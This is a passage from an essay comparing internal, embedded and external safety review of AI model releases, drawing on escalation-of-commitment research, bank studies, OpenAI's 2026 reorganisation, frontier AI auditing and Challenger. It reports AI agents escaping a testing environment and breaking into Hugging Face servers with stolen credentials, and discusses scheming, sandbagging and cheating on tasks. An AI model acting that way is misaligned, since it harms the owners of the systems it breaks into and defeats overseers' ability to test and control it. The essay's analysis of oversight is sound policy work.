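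Later work supports the emphasis on belief. In *The Role of Departmental Thought Worlds in Shaping Escalation of Commitment*, Weeth, Prigge and Homburg (2019) ran four studies with 460 experienced managers from marketing and from research and development, and again found that how managers updated their beliefs was a key link to escalation. Managers from both departments escalated heavily, but marketing managers were more inclined to continue when a project was failing for technical reasons, and research managers when it was failing in the market. This may be because people underrate the kind of problem they know least about. If so, separation alone isn't enough, because an independent reviewer who doesn't understand the fault may still be too lenient.

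### The arithmetic of a favourable belief

Suppose a release team is 90 percent confident that a model is safe, or odds of 9 to 1. A test then gives a result that is ten times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the team should divide its odds by ten. That leaves odds of 0.9 to 1, or about 47 percent confidence that the model is safe.

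A believer might count the evidence at half strength. Because independent pieces of evidence multiply, half the strength of a tenfold result is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Dividing the starting odds of 9 to 1 by that leaves about 2.8 to 1, or 74 percent. After moving that far, the believer may feel open-minded, but would need a second, equally bad result to reach the 47 percent that the first one justified. A separate reviewer who started at 90 percent and gave the evidence the same half weight would also end up at 74 percent.

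A reviewer who starts at 50 percent and gives the result its full weight ends at 9 percent and will almost certainly object to the release. Whether 9 percent is a better answer, and so a success for separate review, depends on whether 50 percent was a better place to start.

If 900 of 1,000 comparable models are safe, a test that flags 8 percent of safe models and 80 percent of unsafe ones will flag 72 safe models and 80 unsafe ones. A flagged model then has a 47 percent chance of being safe, and the sceptical reviewer's estimate of 9 percent is further from that than the believer's 74 percent. If only half of the 1,000 models were safe, the reviewer's estimate would be right. For a new kind of model, there may be no record of how many comparable models were safe, so reasonable people can disagree about how likely it is to be safe before the test.

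The sceptic's mistake may still be less dangerous, since releasing an unsafe model can do much more harm than delaying a safe one. But a company can allow for that by requiring high confidence before release, without needing a reviewer who is too pessimistic. If it required 95 percent confidence, even the believer, at 74 percent, would not release this model. If it required 70 percent, the believer would release it, but someone who had weighed the test properly would not.

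### When newcomers also continue

Someone who had no part in a decision can still become committed to it. Gunia and colleagues had 55 undergraduates take over Staw's imaginary company from another student, who had put $5 million into the division that then did worse. Those who first imagined the other student's thoughts and feelings gave that division more of the next $10 million than those who tried to stay objective. In a second experiment, with 54 students, participants who took the perspective of a manager who had made a bad hire offered the employee larger pay rises and more holiday as a result.

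The third experiment used 33 economics students, who should have known that money already spent is no reason to spend more. Some first wrote about a time they had worked with others, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. Those who wrote about working with others invested more in the failing division and felt worse about themselves when they learned how it had done, as if the failure were partly theirs.

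The experiments were small, and the results of two only just reached statistical significance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect held up, it would matter at an AI developer, because a separate reviewer there would share an employer with the release team and probably much else. Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders.

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, combined the two most successful remedies from the 1997 study, a newcomer and an imposed stopping rule. The combination worked less well than the newcomer alone. Liang gave a version of the valve case to 128 MBA students. Some launched and managed the valve, while others took over after two years. In some versions the company required a market share of at least 25 percent, and the valve had reached 23.75 percent.

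Without the rule, 35.5 percent of newcomers kept the valve, compared with 66.7 percent of the people responsible for it. With the rule, 68.8 percent of newcomers kept the valve, even though it had failed the rule. In a second experiment, the minimum was 10 percent and the valve had 9.5 percent. The rule again raised the share of newcomers who continued, from 25 to 56 percent.

Liang's explanation is that the rule became a target. Participants who saw that the valve had nearly reached 25 percent saw it as close to success, and paid less attention to whether it could ever meet the company's larger goals. A model that barely exceeds a safety framework's limit could have the same effect on a reviewer, who might feel that a little more work on the safeguards would be enough.

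The finding doesn't overturn the earlier ones. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, also found minimum targets to be among the most effective remedies, and Liang still recommends stopping rules. The experiments tested only near misses, didn't establish how near a miss has to be, and left participants free to disregard the rule. But they challenge the idea that prior belief explains everything, because the newcomers had not been asked to form a view of the valve before its launch. On Liang's account, they only needed to believe, when they made the decision, that the target was within reach.

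Two of the 1997 researchers later found that keeping the same decision-maker was better than bringing in a new one when the project had first been described as a real option, meaning that an early investment buys the right, but not the obligation, to continue later. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* (Boulding, Guha and Staelin, 2017), people who had seen this description took later bad news more seriously and were less likely to escalate. Perhaps it had prepared them to treat a particular event as a reason to stop. A release team that had planned from the start around one crucial test might similarly take a failure more seriously than a reviewer who saw it as one result among dozens.

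### New products and formal gates

People seem to find it especially hard to give up on something new. Schmidt and Calantone (1998), in *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, had managers make a series of decisions about a hypothetical product whose forecasts kept getting worse. The product was either innovative or a slightly smaller and cheaper version of an existing one, and the figures were the same for both. Managers were still more optimistic about the innovative product and more likely to continue it, in many cases all the way to market. This suggests that a developer should worry more about its judgement of a model with new abilities than of a minor update.

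Schmidt's doctoral thesis, *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (1996), had tested two further influences on 285 business people from executive MBA programmes. Personal responsibility for starting a project generally raised commitment to it, and this effect didn't fade over three review stages. The credibility of whoever supplied the bad news had no effect, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to solve the problem by hiring more respected testers while leaving the decision with the release team.

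Being able to intervene can also make people overconfident. In three experiments in Guha's *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment* (2009), managers who thought they could use their skill to control an outside factor overestimated their influence on it, which led them to make worse decisions about the project. Engineers who can always add another safeguard may be more prone to this mistake than a reviewer who can't change the model.

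Many companies already try to prevent escalation with a stage-gate process, which divides a project into stages and has managers decide at a gate before each one whether to continue. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated money under such a process. Early on, uncertainty made it hard to prove a business case wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the project and reluctant to update the case. When they did revise a case downwards, the extra attention this attracted seemed to make the company less likely to end the project. *Stage-Gate Escalation* reports the same three findings at a second company.

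The trouble at Sony Ericsson began before a case reached the gate, so a more independent gatekeeper might not have solved it. Deployment review is vulnerable in the same way, because the most relevant results come from testing the final version of a model, which happens close to launch.

### Changing decision-makers in banks

Banks provide a test outside the laboratory because they often change who is in charge of a loan and eventually learn whether the borrower repays. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, banks tended to set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. Bad loans didn't predict departures, so the pattern didn't arise simply because managers lost their jobs over bad loans.

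However, managers can leave for other reasons connected with a bank's condition. Sarkar, in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. Their successors also set aside more for bad loans, and they reduced lending. The new chief executives may have judged the loans more accurately, but they also had a motive to recognise losses quickly, while people would still blame their predecessors.

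*Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) provides the most detailed evidence, from a multinational bank's business lending in Argentina. Each loan officer looked after a set of companies and rated how likely those companies were to repay, so a bad rating reflected on the officer's own work. The bank's policy was to move a company to a different officer after about three years.

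Over the first two years, officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same companies, and less useful for predicting default. By the end of the second year, companies with the best rating were as likely to default as those with the next best, after the researchers adjusted for the other banks' ratings. A year later, when a handover was imminent, the gap in likelihood of default was 28 percentage points. Ratings became more accurate in the same way even where no handover took place in the third year, so the officers had evidently known more than they were reporting.

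The officers' career incentives explain why. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15 percent fewer companies, but the penalty was two to four times as large if a successor revealed the bad news instead. New officers faced no penalty for downgrading a company in their first six months. Their ratings were about as accurate as those of the officers they replaced, so they don't seem to have invented problems to look vigilant.

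Belief inertia can't easily explain why officers become accurate just before someone checks their work. This is evidence for separate review that doesn't rely on the argument about conviction. A second reader can make the first more honest, even if the second is no better at judging the evidence.

McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, found that closer monitoring and changes of decision-maker both reduced escalation in commercial lending, but that the prospect of intervention could also increase it. Some lenders avoided downgrading risky borrowers so that the bank wouldn't intervene, and increased their commitment to those borrowers. Argentina may have differed because handovers there followed a fixed schedule, whatever rating the officer gave. A release team that could avoid a separate review by reporting milder test results would have the same incentive as the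 lenders who avoided downgrades.

Changing the person in charge also has a drawback. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, found that borrowers were less likely to get new loans from their bank while their loan officer was on leave. Officers know things about borrowers that aren't in the file, and the harm from losing an officer depended partly on whether the officer had a reason to pass that knowledge on. A separate reviewer of an AI model would similarly rely on the release team, which would have little reason to volunteer what it knew about the model's faults.

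## The case for review inside the development team

If the release team has most of the knowledge about a model's faults, one answer is to put the reviewers on that team. The people who train a model watch it for months and notice things that never reach a written report, such as a test it passed for an odd reason. Royer's exit champions had this sort of first-hand knowledge, and she thought believers would have dismissed them without it.

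Supporters of embedded review also want reviewers involved early enough to change how a model is trained. If a model has learned to cheat on tasks, a reviewer who discovers this during training can change what the training rewards. A reviewer who discovers it just before launch can add filters, restrict access or argue for a delay, but can change the training only by persuading the company to train the model again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes training changes of this kind. The company's researchers are improving the systems that score a model's behaviour in training, so that they discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, and are training models to be more honest about their own actions.

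A review at the point of release cannot prevent harm that happens before launch. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task.

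Another argument, a political one, is that a separate team hears about decisions late and colleagues learn to work around it. OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, is a partial example, since it did research and did not approve releases. When its co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, Daily Maverick (2024) reported his complaint that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and fighting for resources. His account shows that a team with its own name and leaders can still lose arguments about resources. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied by promising a "very tight feedback loop" and a harmony of safety and capabilities, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

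Finally, a gatekeeper may make everyone else less careful. An engineer who notices something strange can assume the safety department will catch it, while the department assumes an engineer would have mentioned it. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) also warns that people may file concerns with a central team and nobody then acts on them. TNW adds that many security organisations have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason. The worry is plausible, but nothing in OpenAI's experience tests it directly.

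### OpenAI's 2026 reorganisation

In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one executive. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He told Zeff that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

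Critics objected to the reporting line. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* pointed out that Jain reported to Glaese and Glaese to Chen, so the person at the top of the safety organisation was also responsible for research. Chen had already been given safety that spring, and Brockman security, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which summarised a report in The Information. In *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Stan (2026) counted the July change as the second of its kind in less than two years. Because the July change tightened an existing arrangement, comparing OpenAI before and after that month would not be a clean test of separate versus embedded review.

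The August dispute concerned the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly called the change "streamlining" ahead of its planned stock market listing.

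OpenAI denied the central claim on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, now described simply as head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic in February and moved on to study the implications of self-improving AI. TNW added the denial to its article but left the rest unchanged, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

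Both sides therefore agree that different leaders handle the different risks and that Scandinaro has left the post. They disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists. This matters less than it may seem, because even in OpenAI's account only Jain is responsible for all the risks, and Jain also runs the rest of safety. A model that is moderately worrying in several areas could be harder to spot without someone whose whole job is to look across them. But TNW's claim that the decisions now sit inside "the teams shipping the product" is overstated if the specialists report to the head of safety. OpenAI describes a safety organisation inside research, with some specialists close to development, rather than fully embedded review.

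Brockman's stated reason for the restructuring summarizes the case for embedding review in development teams. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, he said that technical progress required "more robust" safeguards and that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He may well have been sincere, and his explanation is consistent with what he and Altman had said in 2024. But he was also leading OpenAI's product teams, and in July had taken on the strategy for selling the products, as Zeff reported. An executive with those duties would have reasons to prefer integration even if it made reviews weaker.

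By then OpenAI had slowed some of its own work. On 7 August it determined that Astra, which it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. TNW cites the slowdown as evidence that something inside the company could still stop a model, but it is hard to credit the new structure for it. The threshold was older than the reorganisation, the Hugging Face break-in had put OpenAI under pressure, and the company didn't say who made the decision. According to The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's published rules, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides.

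OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, use inside the company, and release to customers. This fits the view behind embedded review that safety work should start long before launch, but it doesn't settle who should make the final decision at launch.

### The price of bad news

A team that sees a problem and isn't afraid to report it may still keep the bad news to itself. Simester and Zhang (2010), in *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?*, attribute this to how companies reward managers. They assume that a company wants a manager both to make good products succeed and to kill products for which demand will be low. A reward for success encourages the first, but it also encourages the manager to continue with a poor product, which might still succeed. The company can also pay managers for killing products, but this weakens the reward for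 success, because a manager can then earn money without succeeding. The company must then either pay an even larger success bonus or accept that it will keep investing in some bad products.

To illustrate the conflict with invented numbers, suppose a manager must put in effort worth $30,000 to develop a product, and the company can't observe that effort. Demand is equally likely to be high or low, and only the manager learns which, after doing the work. The product succeeds 80 percent of the time if demand is high and 20 percent if it is low, but it never succeeds without the manager's work.

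If the company pays only for success, the manager always continues and succeeds half the time, so a bonus of $60,000 just covers the effort. A manager who has learned that demand is low still expects $12,000 from continuing, and won't kill the product for less. But once there is a payment for killing products, a lazy manager can do nothing, report low demand and take the money. With a success bonus *b* and a payment *k* for killing, the company needs both

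*k* ≥ 0.2*b*, so that the manager reports low demand, and

0.4*b* + 0.5*k* − 30,000 ≥ *k*, so that working beats doing nothing and killing the product.

The cheapest solution is a bonus of $100,000 and a payment of $20,000. This raises the manager's average pay from $30,000 to $50,000, so honest reports cost the company $20,000 per product. Since only half the products have low demand, paying for honest reports is worthwhile only if cancelling a low-demand product saves more than $40,000.

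Separation lowers this price if the reviewer can find bad news without the manager's help. If the reviewer could measure demand independently and kill the product, the company could go back to rewarding only success. A $75,000 bonus earned 40 percent of the time would again cost $30,000 on average, so it would be worth paying such a reviewer up to $20,000. A reviewer who caught only half of the concealed cases would still cut the price of honesty to about $8,600, provided managers who were caught got nothing. The loan officers in Argentina became more accurate just before a handover in response to a similar threat.

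But if the reviewer knows only what the manager reports, the company must still pay $20,000 for honest reporting, and it has to pay the reviewer too. AI developers face both problems to some degree. A separate reviewer with full access to a model can test its ability to break into computers without relying on the release team's opinion, but may never hear about strange behaviour that the team saw during training. An embedded reviewer is more likely to see that behaviour directly. But if that reviewer's promotion depends on the release, the company has another employee it must pay to report bad news.

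Simester and Zhang also analyse how the timing of information affects the decision to invest. In the example above, the problem would disappear if the manager learned about demand before doing any work. A success bonus of $37,500 would then be enough to get high-demand products built, and continuing with a low-demand one would not be worth the effort, so the firm would pay nothing extra for honest reports. This is a good argument for looking for faults early, since a team that has not yet spent months on a model has less to lose by reporting a fault, but an early search cannot find faults that appear only in the finished model.

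The analogy also assumes that the company wants to hear bad news. A company loses its own money on a product that nobody buys, but outsiders may bear much of the harm from an unsafe model, so its managers may decide that honesty isn't worth it.

### Shared beliefs, deadlines and managers

The main objection to embedded review is that reviewers who work closely with the development team have the same reasons as everyone else on it to see a model favourably. They have read the same optimistic updates, so belief inertia can affect them even if no one pressures them. They work to the same deadlines, which, as Chen acknowledged in the memo, were getting shorter. And if one manager is responsible for both progress and safety, that manager may settle a dispute between the two without anyone higher up hearing the case for delay.

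People who work closely with a model can also miss what it is doing. The Hugging Face breakout went on for months before anyone caught it, according to TNW. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The builders had the best access to these systems, but both they and the company's safety staff had decided in advance where to look.

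Defenders of embedded review can reply that a separate team inside the same company doesn't escape most of these pressures. Its members also hold shares, want promotion and can lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, even though talking to METR was his job.

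In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that safety staff "see risks before anyone else", but can act on them only if they are free to speak. They also warned that internal and external communications about the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Whether OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly cannot be judged without the evidence from its investigation. Either way, their letter supports half of the embedded position, because people near the work are useful witnesses, but it also shows how much those witnesses depend on their employer. Such fears predate the 2026 reorganisation. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a "chilling effect" on staff who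 tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI.

This reply weakens the case for separate review inside the company, but it doesn't show that an embedded reviewer should decide whether to release a model. A reviewer can sit with the developers, see the raw results and suggest changes during training while a manager outside the release team decides the reviewer's pay and promotion. This keeps most of the information advantage and removes one of the pressures on the reviewer, although it won't stop the reviewer from coming to like the model.

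Clear rules can also make review depend less on an embedded reviewer's courage. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, the most serious kind of alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, so nobody has to win an argument for stopping first. But the research team helps decide whether the alarm is false, and it has the most work to lose from a pause.

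## The case for reviewers outside the company

An AI company can give its safety reviewers their own manager and budget, but they still depend on it for their pay and often own its shares. Some will also have joined because they believe in its goals. Advocates of external review argue that no reporting line inside the company can remove these ties. Experiments by Gunia and colleagues weakly support this argument, since student participants came to treat another person's failing investment as partly their own.

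Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, go further and call self-evaluation by developers structurally incapable of ensuring safety. They argue that commercial pressure leads companies to design tests that confirm a model is ready to launch. Internal testers, mostly adult technical professionals, also have trouble imagining how a child or a confused older person would respond to a model, and tests before launch miss harms that build up over months of use. But only the commercial pressure is specific to company employees. A company could hire child psychologists and keep testing after launch, while an outside firm with only engineers and three weeks to test would have the same gaps. "Incapable" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision in August to slow its own training, although the company was under outside pressure at the time.

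### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for external review of the companies that build the most capable models. Several of its authors work for organisations that already test models for developers, so they know the practical problems but also stand to gain if auditing grows.

Under the plan, auditors would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, because an audit of the public model alone could miss a riskier one that only staff use. The plan has four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors see and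 how much they take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of training logs, records of computing use, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
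| 3 (high) | Several years | All models and their weights, training data, internal messages about safety | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they thought level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, but hoped that heavy investment might make both possible in 2027. This limits what auditing can do for now. A level 1 or 2 audit could catch a mistake by a release team that sincerely believes in its model, but a company determined to hide a problem might well pass it.

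### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model was unable to scheme, meaning to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human to do this, and its tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

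*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people from outside the company with backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, working mainly from published documents. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

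The safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own thresholds, one of which was a loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind also wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment" but did not specify whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it only as research.

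They also challenged DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from it that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both events were accidents, so neither shows a saboteur escaping notice, and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one routine change can do enormous damage without any stealth, which casts doubt on the premise.

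The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini was not as stealthy as the best humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the same would be true in real use. Among other things, DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in a developer's argument with about four person-months of work, though those gaps don't mean that the model was dangerous. It appeared ten months after Gemini's model card, too late to influence the release, so it cannot show whether a developer would delay a launch because of such gaps.

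Some of the process advice would help counter belief inertia. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out how a model could cause harm, first individually and then as a group, before comparing their analysis with the developer's. Participants in the valve experiment formed their opinions from a hopeful report, and reviewers who start with a developer's safety case could do the same. The team also set out to show that the system was unsafe. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but a reviewer who must also decide on the release may overestimate the danger.

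Developers should explain which decision a safety case supports, describe the system and where staff will use it, and identify the weakest parts of the argument. They should also give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence. With closer contact with the developers, the reviewers could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing.

### Government testing and the EU code

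The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both tested models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies found safety problems that developers fixed before launch.

But AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Anthropic declined to submit a model, for the second time in a month by Kelly's count in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The White House then reversed its request, and access resumed after 17 days, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even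 in that short time, a developer could have launched a model that AISI had never seen.

By November the American centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

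Another American programme, which began with an executive order in June 2026, tests how well models can hack. Participating developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a qualifying model before they release it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch a mistake. Participation is voluntary, and DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that in August the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined. The White House finalised the testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains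 hidden* (2026). Government testers don't share the developers' revenue, but they answer to politicians who may have their own reasons to want a model released or kept from another country.

The European Union comes closest to making external review compulsory. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, both before and after the models go on the market. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. When Brundage and colleagues were writing, many developers had signed, though Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The code exempts models that are similarly safe to one already assessed. It also exempts developers that search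 for qualified evaluators and find none, which could happen often while evaluators are scarce.

### Who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, an Indian state, the most polluting industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept hiring and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

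Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most.

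Because the experiment changed several things at once, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from how auditors were chosen and paid. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much, as the prospect of a handover mattered for the loan officers in Argentina. Pollution is also easier to audit than a model, since the law sets a numerical limit and a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Even so, the result is a serious warning for AI. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, external review could be worse than none, because the public would trust a favourable report more than the company's own word.

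Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be financially independent of the companies they audit. An auditor's fee would not depend on the findings, lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and audit firms would avoid depending heavily on one client. That last rule is difficult to follow in an industry with so few large developers. Even under these rules, a firm that wants repeat business would have a reason to please its client, so Brundage and colleagues would prefer someone else to pay, perhaps insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. They do not recommend one of these over the others, but want progress by the end of 2026.

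### Access, staff and secrets

Auditors would still depend on developers for access even if someone else paid them. Most outside evaluators can use a model only as an ordinary customer would, and developers strongly influence what those with more access examine, when they examine it and what they publish. An evaluator that hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften its criticism, even if a charity covers all its costs.

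Random assignment, as in Gujarat, also needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. The proposal would therefore let recent employees of a developer take narrow technical roles in an audit, but not lead it.

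Giving auditors deeper access makes leaks more likely, and a leak of a model's weights could do more harm than the audit prevents. To reduce this risk, auditors could work on company premises or use monitored devices, and a company could divide its most sensitive material among several auditors. But each auditor would then find it harder to notice a danger that spans several areas. Secrecy can also discourage staff from helping outsiders, a concern that the firings at OpenAI raised.

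Outsiders also have to use much the same imperfect methods as the developers. AISI itself warned in November that current safety techniques have significant limitations and may not be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has still included independent verification among his principles for a 2027 AI agreement between the G20 countries.

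### Why outsiders need a reviewer inside

Brundage and colleagues present auditing as an addition to internal safety work, and under their plan it could not replace that work. At the two lower levels, auditors rely heavily on documents and test results that the company's staff produce. A level 2 auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests, which is of little use if the company hasn't run good ones. The DeepMind reviewers spent some of their three months preparing risk analyses and system descriptions that a strong internal reviewer could have given them on the first day. Outsiders on a short engagement will also miss most of a model's training, when its faults are easiest to fix.

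By Simester and Zhang's reasoning, an outsider is worth paying only if they can find bad news that managers withhold. An auditor who can question the internal reviewers in private and read the warnings that managers overruled may learn of faults that no test of the finished model would reveal.

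## What happened when other industries separated promotion from safety

Managers overruled a warning like that the night before the space shuttle Challenger took off in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members. NASA, the American space agency, already had safety staff and has reorganised them several times since, so its history lets us compare different kinds of separation within one organisation. The aircraft, nuclear power and drug industries provide further cases, in which a government agency had the final say.

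### Challenger

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, whose sections were sealed with rubber O-rings. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C), and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and more soot had got past them than on other flights. In a teleconference the evening before the launch, Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

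NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, reacted badly. George Hardy, a senior engineer there, said he was "appalled" but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

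Lund later explained the change to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol couldn't prove it, because Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold mattered and gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Under the usual rule, so much uncertainty would have been a reason to wait. A release team reverses the burden of proof in the same way when it asks a tester to prove a model dangerous.

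The engineers had seen and described the fault, so this was not a case of Royer's collective belief. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers gave way to please a major customer. Marshall's managers may have been more sincere, since testimony and letters from the time show they thought the boosters could fly safely with some damage to the rings.

None of this reached the launch director or the two most senior officials in the shuttle programme. They also didn't know that after serious O-ring damage in 1985, the booster project had placed a formal constraint on further launches, which its manager, Larry Mulloy, then waived for six flights in a row. Mulloy could impose and lift the constraint without telling anyone above him.

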